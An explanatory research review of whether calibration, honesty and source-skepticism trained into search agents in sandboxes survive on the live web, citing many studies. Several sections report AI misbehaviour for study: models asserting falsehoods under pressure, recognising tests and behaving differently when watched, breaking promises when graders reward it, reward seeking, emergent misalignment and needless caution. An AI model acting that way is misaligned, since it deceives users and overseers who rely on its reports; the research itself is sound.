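# Whether Honesty, Hedging and Source-Skepticism Learned in Sandboxes Survive in the Open World

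## What are epistemic dispositions, and how would we know that one survived?

An AI agent is a large language model that can take actions, such as running searches, opening web pages and executing code, before it answers a user. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a behavior more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward. Much of this training takes place in a sandbox, a closed environment where designers control the data, tools and correct answers. Developers then deploy the agents in the open world, where they work for real users with live data that nobody has curated for them.

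An epistemic disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent forms, checks and reports beliefs, such as hedging when the evidence is thin or looking for a second source before repeating a surprising claim. These habits matter because users often rely on an agent's answers without checking the sources it cites, as Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi note in *BlindToChange* (2026). Whether the habits last outside the sandbox is a question about transfer, which occurs when a trained behavior persists in situations unlike those of training.

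### Habits and abilities

Philosophers usually tie a disposition to a trigger and a typical response. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a thing is soluble, roughly, if it would dissolve when put into water. Hedging fits the same pattern, with weak evidence as the trigger and lower stated confidence as the response. But a missing response does not prove that the disposition is missing. Arsenic, for example, is still poisonous when someone swallows it with the antidote. If an agent fails to hedge on the live web, it may have lost the disposition, something in the new setting may be suppressing it, or the agent may not have recognized that the evidence was weak.

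AI researchers call a disposition a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. One propensity it discusses is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of speaking beyond one's knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities play a major role in how a system performs, and offers a mathematical model of both propensities and capabilities.

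We can study epistemic dispositions without settling whether a language model really believes anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant virtues by behavior. On this definition, an agent that reliably avoids false assertions, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views functions like an epistemically virtuous person, whatever its internal states.

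### The dispositions

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of its answers that are correct. If the agent says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct.

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence, or the agent's own knowledge, is insufficient. A chatbot abstains only in what it says, but an agent can also take actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, therefore separates refusing in words from holding back the action. For example, an agent that makes a payment and then expresses doubt has abstained too late. The benchmark pairs each task in which the agent should act with one in which it should stop, and it scores both so that an agent can't get full marks by refusing everything.

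Honesty means saying what one believes, which is different from believing what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It first gives a model a task that creates an incentive to assert something false, such as drafting a press statement. It then asks the model neutrally about the same fact, several times, to establish what it believes. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Accuracy is scored by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14, although the two scores had a weak positive correlation across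 all the models tested.

Some philosophers find this definition of honesty too thin. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) borrows a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, and she believes it, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the paper's account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person reason to trust the speaker's cooperation, and Mary's answer clearly does not. The paper also recounts an objection from Evans and colleagues, who would hold AI systems to truthfulness instead, because a system that only has to state its beliefs has an incentive to believe whatever is convenient to say.

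The philosophers seem right about Mary, but misleading omissions are hard to score. MASK by design counts only explicit falsehoods, so a model could do well on it and still mislead by omission, as Mary did. Honesty about oneself is the special case that concerns the agent's own conduct, such as whether it opened the page it cites or ran the check it reports.

Source-skepticism means trusting a source only as much as its reliability and corroboration warrant. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes the underlying skill as source criticism, which consists of choosing reliable sources, reading them reliably and combining them into a reliable account. An agent also needs a settled way to respond when evidence is missing or contradictory. Distrust alone does not qualify as source-skepticism. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) prompted six models to check the statistics they were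 given, and every model that lowered its trust in impossible figures also lowered its trust in valid ones.

Recognizing the better source is not enough either. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting sources with unequal track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which claim it supported. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap moved its choices by the full 100 percentage points.

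Agents show the same split between ability and habit when checking whether a fact is current. Phukan and colleagues ask agents directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. They also ask for veteran British computer scientists who might write a foreword to a new book. With high reasoning effort, agents almost always answer direct questions about recent deaths correctly. On requests like the one about the foreword, their accuracy is a median 27.5 points lower. In many of these failures, the agent had not looked up whether the person was still alive.

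All these habits can also vary independently of task success, the share of questions an agent gets right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model answering from memory with the same model after RL training to use search. Its accuracy on a set of everyday factual questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. But its average confidence on questions it got wrong in every condition also rose, from 0.879 to 0.948, which made its mistakes harder for a user to spot.

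### A typical sandbox

Xuan and colleagues took their training environment, a good example of its kind, from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a question and reasons in writing. When it lacks a fact, it writes a search query. A fixed retriever, E5, compares the query with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three of them. The model reads these and either searches again, up to a set limit, or commits to an answer. The questions come from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

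That reward doesn't measure confidence, candor or the choice of sources, and "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists other rewards, including ones for partial word overlap with the known answer, for retrying a search and for the quality of the evidence. Training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia is common, though. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), another survey, names four systems that do this, including R1-Searcher and ReSearch.

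Developers have practical reasons to train agents in sandboxes. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two copies of an agent, one trained on a local Wikipedia corpus and one on live Google results. Local training ran 13.1 times faster and incurred no search fees, and the resulting agent reached over 96% of the accuracy of the copy trained online. Accuracy transferred well, but an agent could match that figure while overstating its confidence on every question.

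### What the open world changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets. The mildest kind is a new set of questions with the same tools and sources.

Less reliable sources are a bigger change. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on live search. They object that using a fixed corpus assumes the corpus contains the answer. On the real web, the answer may be missing or outdated. Search quality varies, pages come in many formats, and some sites return irrelevant content or nothing to automated readers.

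Facts also go out of date. The Bayeux Tapestry Museum would normally belong in any Normandy itinerary, but it is closed until October 2027, and an agent relying on its training will recommend it anyway. The open web also contains scam pages written to deceive their readers, whereas a 2018 copy of Wikipedia has plenty of mistakes but hardly anyone wrote its articles to trick an AI agent. Finally, a model may be able to tell from the setting whether it is being tested. Ren and colleagues avoid placeholder names such as "John Doe" in their prompts because a model that recognizes a test (evaluation awareness) might behave differently in real use.

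On the live web these shifts happen together. Experiments there are realistic, but when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell which shift was responsible. Researchers can identify the cause by changing one thing at a time, but such an experiment is still a sandbox, even if its pages are noisy.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration has the best-developed measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten groups:

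$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within that group. The Brier score skips the grouping and takes the mean squared difference between each stated confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

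$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80 of 100 sandbox questions right. On the live web, it gets only 50 of 100 right. It might keep stating 80% confidence, or it might lower its stated confidence to 50%.

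| Setting | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 80% | 80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Live web, confidence unchanged | 80% | 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Live web, confidence lowered | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent's task success on the web is the same whether or not it lowers its confidence, but it stays calibrated only if it does. Even then, its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. When every answer carries the same confidence, the Brier score equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of right answers, and $p(1-p)$ is largest when the agent is right half the time. So a rising Brier score can mean only that the questions got harder. AUROC is 0.5 in every row because the agent's confidence never varies, so it can't help a user pick out the bad answers, however well calibrated the agent is on average.

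A model's stated confidence is also only part of the disposition. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites recent work in which the confidence models reported in static questioning did not predict how they behaved in interactive tasks.

### The test of survival

Suppose a trained agent has a low calibration error on the live web. That does not show that its training survived, because it might have done just as well with no training. A high error does not show that the training vanished, because the new questions may be harder for everyone. The way around both problems is to compare a trained agent with an untrained one in the sandbox, compare them again outside it, and ask how much of the trained advantage remains:

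$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{untrained error} - \text{trained error, outside}}{\text{untrained error} - \text{trained error, in the sandbox}}$$

Damani and colleagues provide data to try this on. They trained one copy of a model on a version of HotpotQA with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and another with their own method, RLCR, which subtracts from that reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. They then tested the models on six other question sets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. The calibration errors (ECE) were as follows.

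| Model | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The RLCR model's error grows sevenfold, which is alarming on its own, but the model keeps part of its advantage over both baselines. The choice of baseline can nearly double the apparent survival rate. The advantage over the untrained model falls from 0.50 to 0.19, so 38% remains, while the advantage over the model with ordinary RL falls from 0.34 to 0.25, so 74% remains. The 38% measures how much of the benefit from the whole course of training survives. The 74% isolates the calibration part of the reward, because the RLCR and ordinary RL models both had RL on the same questions.

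The model trained with ordinary RL was better calibrated than the untrained model on HotpotQA and worse calibrated everywhere else, but its disposition most likely didn't change outside the sandbox. It was probably close to certain of every answer throughout, and only its accuracy changed. It answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 53.9% of the others. An agent that always claimed total certainty would therefore have calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46, exactly the figures in the table. The model's AUROC was also 0.50, or chance, in both places.

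The other six sets are still closed collections with known answers, so this is evidence of transfer to new questions, but not to the open world. Many studies have no untrained comparison. Phukan and colleagues tested models on live search, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on constructed scenarios, but neither group compared its models with copies that had not received a particular piece of training. Their results therefore describe default behavior, which matters to users, but they cannot show whether a habit learned in a sandbox survived.

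## Why might a disposition learned in a sandbox fail outside it?

The RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, although the model had not changed. A trained habit can fail like this for several reasons that call for different remedies. For instance, a few hundred labeled examples from the live web might correct an agent's confidence levels but would do little for an agent that never learned to check its sources.

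### Calibration belongs to a distribution

Calibration describes an agent and a set of questions together. Let $c$ be the stated confidence and $x$ a situation, meaning the question, the evidence the agent found and the answer it gave. Suppose training worked perfectly, so that $P(\text{correct} \mid c) = c$ in the sandbox. In the open world, situations follow a different distribution, $Q$, and the share of right answers at confidence $c$ becomes

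$$Q(\text{correct} \mid c) = \sum_x Q(x \mid c)\,Q(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The first factor is the share of answers at that confidence level that come from each situation. The second is how often the agent is right in that situation. If either changes, the sum will usually differ from $c$.

Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence both when several pages agree and when it finds only one page. In the sandbox, pages agree in two thirds of these cases, and the agent is then right 90% of the time. With a single page it is right 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy matches the 80% it reports. On the live web, single pages might be twice as common as agreement, and overall accuracy would fall to 70%. Accuracy could also fall to 70% with the same mix of cases if pages copied from one another and the agent was therefore right only 75% of the time when they agreed.

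Statisticians call a change in the mix alone covariate shift. An agent that reported 90% and 60% separately would be unaffected by it, but would still be overconfident about the copied pages unless something in them revealed the copying.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy on data unlike their training data. It predates language-model agents and tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, worked for mild distortions, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew. Ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks, stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the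 benefit.

Results for language models are mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report confidence on mathematics problems, and their calibration also improved on science questions and trivia, though it remained imperfect. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence signals learned from a model's internal activations carried over between similar datasets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

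The error can also be too much caution. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold for answering on one multiple-choice exam and applied it to another. For two of the model families, Qwen and Gemma, no question on the second exam cleared the threshold.

Recalibration can fix such problems only if right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5 on biomedical questions much harder than the ones used for calibration. On those questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance would, so rescaling it can't help.

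### Shortcuts that earn the same reward

RL reinforces whatever raises the reward, and in a tidy sandbox a bad habit may do that as well as a good one. In a hypothetical sandbox, the top search result is true 98% of the time. One agent simply believes it. Another checks it against a second source, which makes the agent right 99% of the time but reduces its reward by 0.03 for the extra search. On a part of the web where the top result is true only 60% of the time, the first agent would be right 60% of the time and the second 85%.

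| Setting | Reward for believing | Reward for cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0.98 | 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96 |
| Outside | 0.60 | 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82 |

Believing search results scores 0.02 higher than cross-checking them in training, but 0.22 lower in the open world. Removing the search penalty would barely help, since cross-checking would then yield only one more right answer per hundred training questions than belief. Adding unreliable results to the sandbox would help more. If a fraction $f$ of training questions came from the unreliable setting, belief would score $0.98 - 0.38f$ and cross-checking $0.96 - 0.14f$, so cross-checking would score higher once $f$ passed one twelfth, or about 8%.

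In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. A more worrying version is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level, when it is simpler than the real goal or brings reward more often.

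*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest parallel to trusting a source. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it wasn't given, and during training it had a partner that always visited them in the correct order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving. The training reward had been correct throughout, but an agent that learned to follow its partner earned the same score as one that learned to find the correct order.

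Shortcuts can produce needless caution too. Shah and colleagues also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of asking for two unknown values before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, Gopher still responded with questions like "What's 6?"

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition under which training could accept a policy that pursues a proxy for the true goal in deployment. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible score (on a scale from 0 to 1) training is allowed to stop. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, such a policy exists, but the theorem does not establish how likely training is to find it.

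The cross-checking example has a real counterpart in search agents. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a fixed copy of Wikipedia, leaving the passage with the true answer in place. Search-R1, which learned to search through RL on clean Wikipedia, switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously got right. It also searched less, about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.5, and the drop was the same when the repeated claim was true. Three related agents accepted the false claim 70–85% of the time when they never retrieved the original passage, but only 25–34% of the time when they did. The agents could often weigh the evidence correctly, but they stopped searching too soon.

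RL only partly explains this. The model from which Search-R1 started already switched on 61% of questions, so most of the weakness was there before RL. RL had a much larger effect on abstention. After Yang and colleagues gave the same starting model Search-R1's training, it abstained on between 3% and 14% of the questions whose evidence they had deleted, down from 47%. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero reward, guessing is worthwhile whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead earns $-\lambda$ and a right answer earns 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half when $\lambda = 1$.

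Even a search task that looks demanding may not require careful searching. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the OpenSeeker training set, where its test agent averaged 50 retrieval calls per solved question. Yet the answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds, and in 20% of solved questions the model named it before any retrieved page contained it. RL can also strengthen unintended shortcuts. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) found that RL made one model's verdicts more sensitive to reliability labels, even though the labels were not part of the reward.

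### Habits tied to a format

A model may learn the right habit but tie it to features of the training context. The RLCR model, for example, analyzes its uncertainty and then writes a number in a dedicated field. A request for a travel plan has no such field. The model might hedge anyway, or it might have learned to consider its uncertainty only when the prompt asks for a number.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace a set of related failures to this kind of association. Developers assemble training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior and each with its own formatting and phrasing. Models learn these incidental patterns along with the intended behavior. As a result, a model can reject true facts when a question has a particular format. The researchers found unintended behaviors of this kind in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini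 3.

The best measurements concern bad behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and code with hidden security flaws. With 20% flawed code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to put its answer in a Python string, it did so 22.3% of the time. In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes. The model gave misaligned replies to someone bored on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

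Even after extra training on 10,000 good examples, a model first trained on flawed code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. These experiments used fine-tuning on examples, not RL, and were not designed to teach hedging. But the mechanism doesn't seem to require bad behavior, so a good habit could just as easily depend on a cue such as a Python string.

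### Recognizing a test

The most awkward possibility is that a model keeps a habit only when it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a deliberately harmless case in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects) to its Python code during evaluations and leave them out in deployment. This shows that a model can learn such a split, but not that ordinary training produces one. However, models are getting better at recognizing tests. The paper reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized test settings 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

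Ordinary RL could create a milder version unintentionally, because it gives rewards only where there is a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish their task only by breaking the promise.

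The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences than the early checkpoint's did. A model like that may keep its promises only because it thinks someone is grading honesty. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the result describes what RL does by itself and may not describe how a released model behaves.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave worse in tests, rather than better, on the grounds that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on exploitable tasks, and it misbehaved in pursuit of reward but appeared aligned where there was no clear grader.

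### Reasons to expect transfer

A model may learn a general habit more easily than one limited to particular situations, because each added condition is another thing it can get wrong. For example, "hedge when the evidence is thin" is a shorter rule than "hedge when the evidence is thin, the question is trivia and the pages come from Wikipedia".

Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrowly harmful data to become harmful in unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave in just one domain, but only when researchers added a penalty. The version that misbehaved across domains fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution because the phenomenon was brittle in its experiments and highly sensitive to seemingly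 minor properties of the training data.

Good habits can also generalize. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), training models to admit factual errors made them more forthcoming in very different settings. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that both rule violations learned through RL and trained restraint carried over to new versions of a scenario.

The simplicity argument favors a general good habit over a local version of it, but it favors "believe the top result" over both, because that rule is simpler. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a basic class of control problems, the best safe behavior can change much faster from task to task than the best behavior without safety requirements. In experiments with simulated quadcopters and a customer-management agent, models imitated safe and unsafe teachers about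 equally well on training tasks, but those that learned from the safe teacher generalized much less well to new tasks. Cross-checking plausibly has the same difficulty, because what counts as an independent second source depends on the question.

Varied training looks like a better reason for optimism, provided it varies the right things. Langosco and colleagues' agent had already seen a huge range of generated levels, but the coin was at the right-hand wall in all of them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made the agent much better at going for the coin instead of the wall. By the same logic, training on more topics from a clean Wikipedia would do little to teach source-skepticism, while including a few false top search results might help a lot.

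RLCR's training had some of this variety. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often trained on questions it could not properly answer. They offer other possible explanations for RLCR's transfer, including that the model reasons about its uncertainty in words and that its confidence had to keep adapting as its accuracy improved during training.

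Yang and colleagues trained search agents on corpora they had altered by copying true claims, copying false ones, or rewriting or deleting the key passage. When the corpus contained eight copies of a false claim, these agents switched to the false answer 29–31% of the time, at least 30 percentage points less often than seven other RL agents built on the same model. The improvement carried over to search tools not used in training. Still, the agents reached the original passage only about a quarter of the time.

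Random variation can miss the cases that matter if they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore favor an adversary that finds environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For example, if a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze and ignore the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese. This worked better than random variation in their experiments, but not every time, and it requires a sandbox where designers can build and correctly score the revealing cases.

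### What each mechanism predicts

| Cause of failure | Expected outside the sandbox | What should bring the habit back |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in calibration | Overconfidence on harder questions and underconfidence on easier ones | Recalibration on labeled examples from the new setting, if confidence still separates right from wrong |
| Shortcut | Competent searching, with failures concentrated where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Training on cases where the shortcut loses reward |
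| Tie to a format | Different behavior on the same question in a different format | The training format, even in real use |
| Test recognition | Different behavior in tests and real use, even with the same format | A belief that the situation is a test |

An agent that has learned a general habit should keep most of its advantage over an untrained agent when the topic, format or tools change. If it has learned a shortcut instead, it can look better than an untrained agent in the sandbox but do worse outside it. For example, an agent that learned to believe the top result would do worse outside than an untrained agent that sometimes cross-checks.

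However, such a reversal doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut, because constant, near-total confidence was enough to produce a reversal in the model trained with ordinary RL. To identify a shortcut, researchers need to vary the suspected cue while keeping question difficulty fixed.

Test recognition is the hardest of the four to rule out, because a model may recognize an experiment designed to detect it, even a realistic one on the live web. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, but they rarely come with known answers.

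## Do calibrated confidence reports carry over from offline search to live search?

Calibrated confidence has had the most direct test of all these habits. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then tested them on live Google results. Their method builds on RLCR, which rewards correctness and penalizes miscalibration.

### How RLCR works

Let $q$ be the stated confidence and $a$ the outcome, as in the Brier score. Damani and colleagues set the reward to

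$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = a - (q-a)^2$$

They prove that it encourages accuracy and calibration together. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With other penalties, the model can earn more by choosing a worse answer. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and stated with 0% confidence.

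The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA kept part of its advantage on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and tested them on trivia, science and other general questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on the other questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for ordinary RL. The advantage therefore carried over to new subjects from both training sets, but the researchers acknowledge that the remaining error is large. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

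The reward seems to matter more than the prompt. When the researchers asked the ordinary RL model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on the unfamiliar sets fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without the analysis.

None of these models searched for anything. They read the paragraphs they were given or relied on memory.

### Search and overconfidence

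Xuan and colleagues began with a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, giving it a search tool for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. For each tool, they compared three versions of the model: one answering from memory, one prompted to use the tool, and one trained with RL to use it. They measured average confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

| Questions | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use tool | RL with tool |
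|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. The researchers argue that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, so the agent treats having searched as a reason to be sure. This is plausible, but the pilot tested search on trivia and code on mathematics, so the change of subject may explain part of the difference. The code agent was still very overconfident, with 87–89% confidence in answers that were all wrong.

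### When giving up earns more than trying

To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues retrained three Qwen models, with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, in the Search-R1 sandbox, where the agents now had to attach a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer. The first reward was RLCR's with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the penalty:

$$R = a - \lambda(q-a)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, which is RLCR itself, the smallest model looked very well calibrated but was much less accurate than with ordinary Search-R1 training. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions outside its training data, its ECE was 0.027 instead of 0.610, but its accuracy was 21.2% instead of 34.8%. On Natural Questions, which it had trained on, its accuracy was 22.3% instead of 43.1%.

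The average-reward formula offers one possible explanation. Suppose that early in training an agent is right 40% of the time but always states 90% confidence. It earns an average of $0.4^2 - 0.5^2 = -0.09$ per question. If it gave up, submitting an answer with no chance of being right and stating 0% confidence, it would earn 0. Damani and colleagues' proof still holds, because the agent would earn 0.16 by trying and stating 40% confidence. But an overconfident agent can learn to give up before it learns to report its confidence honestly. The incentive to try is also weak on hard questions. A perfectly calibrated agent with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more on average than one that gives up.

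The small model's scores fit this account closely. If an agent always states either 100% or 0% confidence and is never right when it states 0%, its Brier score is the share of its answers that are wrong but stated with 100% confidence. Given the model's accuracy and Brier score on SimpleQA-verified, such an agent would have an AUROC of 0.983. The model's actual AUROC was 0.983, and the same calculation matches to three decimal places on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. If the model behaved this way, it stated 100% confidence in about 24% of its SimpleQA-verified answers, got nearly nine tenths of those right, and stated 0% on the rest, which is close to refusing to answer. It missed many questions that it would have answered correctly with ordinary training.

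Damani and colleagues used the same reward without this loss. Their RLCR model got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, against 63.0% with ordinary RL. Xuan and colleagues suggest that RLCR is sensitive to the training data because right and wrong answers both earn a reward of 0 when the model reports 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan (2026) likewise found that the reward that best balances accuracy and calibration depends on the dataset and application.

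Xuan and colleagues' solution was a margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), under which every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0:

$$R_{\text{MSCR}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the strength of the calibration terms. If both are 1, an answer with 90% confidence earns 1.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong. The overconfident agent that is right 40% of the time now earns $0.4 \times 1.99 - 0.6 \times 0.81 = 0.31$ on average. Giving up still earns 0, so the reward favors trying while the agent learns to lower its confidence.

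MSCR is less novel than it looks, because when $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$ it equals the weighted RLCR reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by a constant. For example, $\beta = 1/2$ gives $\lambda = 1/3$, the other weight that Xuan and colleagues tried. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, an agent can maximize its expected reward by reporting a confidence that differs from its true chance of being right. When $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, an agent with an even chance of being right would do best by reporting 33%.

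In the offline tests, both versions with a margin avoided the collapse. On SimpleQA-verified, the smallest model scored 36.6% with an ECE of 0.192 using MSCR, and 35.8% with an ECE of 0.203 using $\lambda = 1/3$.

### From a fixed Wikipedia to live Google

For the live test, Xuan and colleagues kept the SimpleQA-verified questions and replaced the Wikipedia retriever with Serper, which returns Google results. They compared agents trained with MSCR to agents with ordinary Search-R1 training, which isolates the effect of the calibration reward. Each cell below lists the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for MSCR.

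| Model | Search | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Wikipedia | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Google | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Google | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
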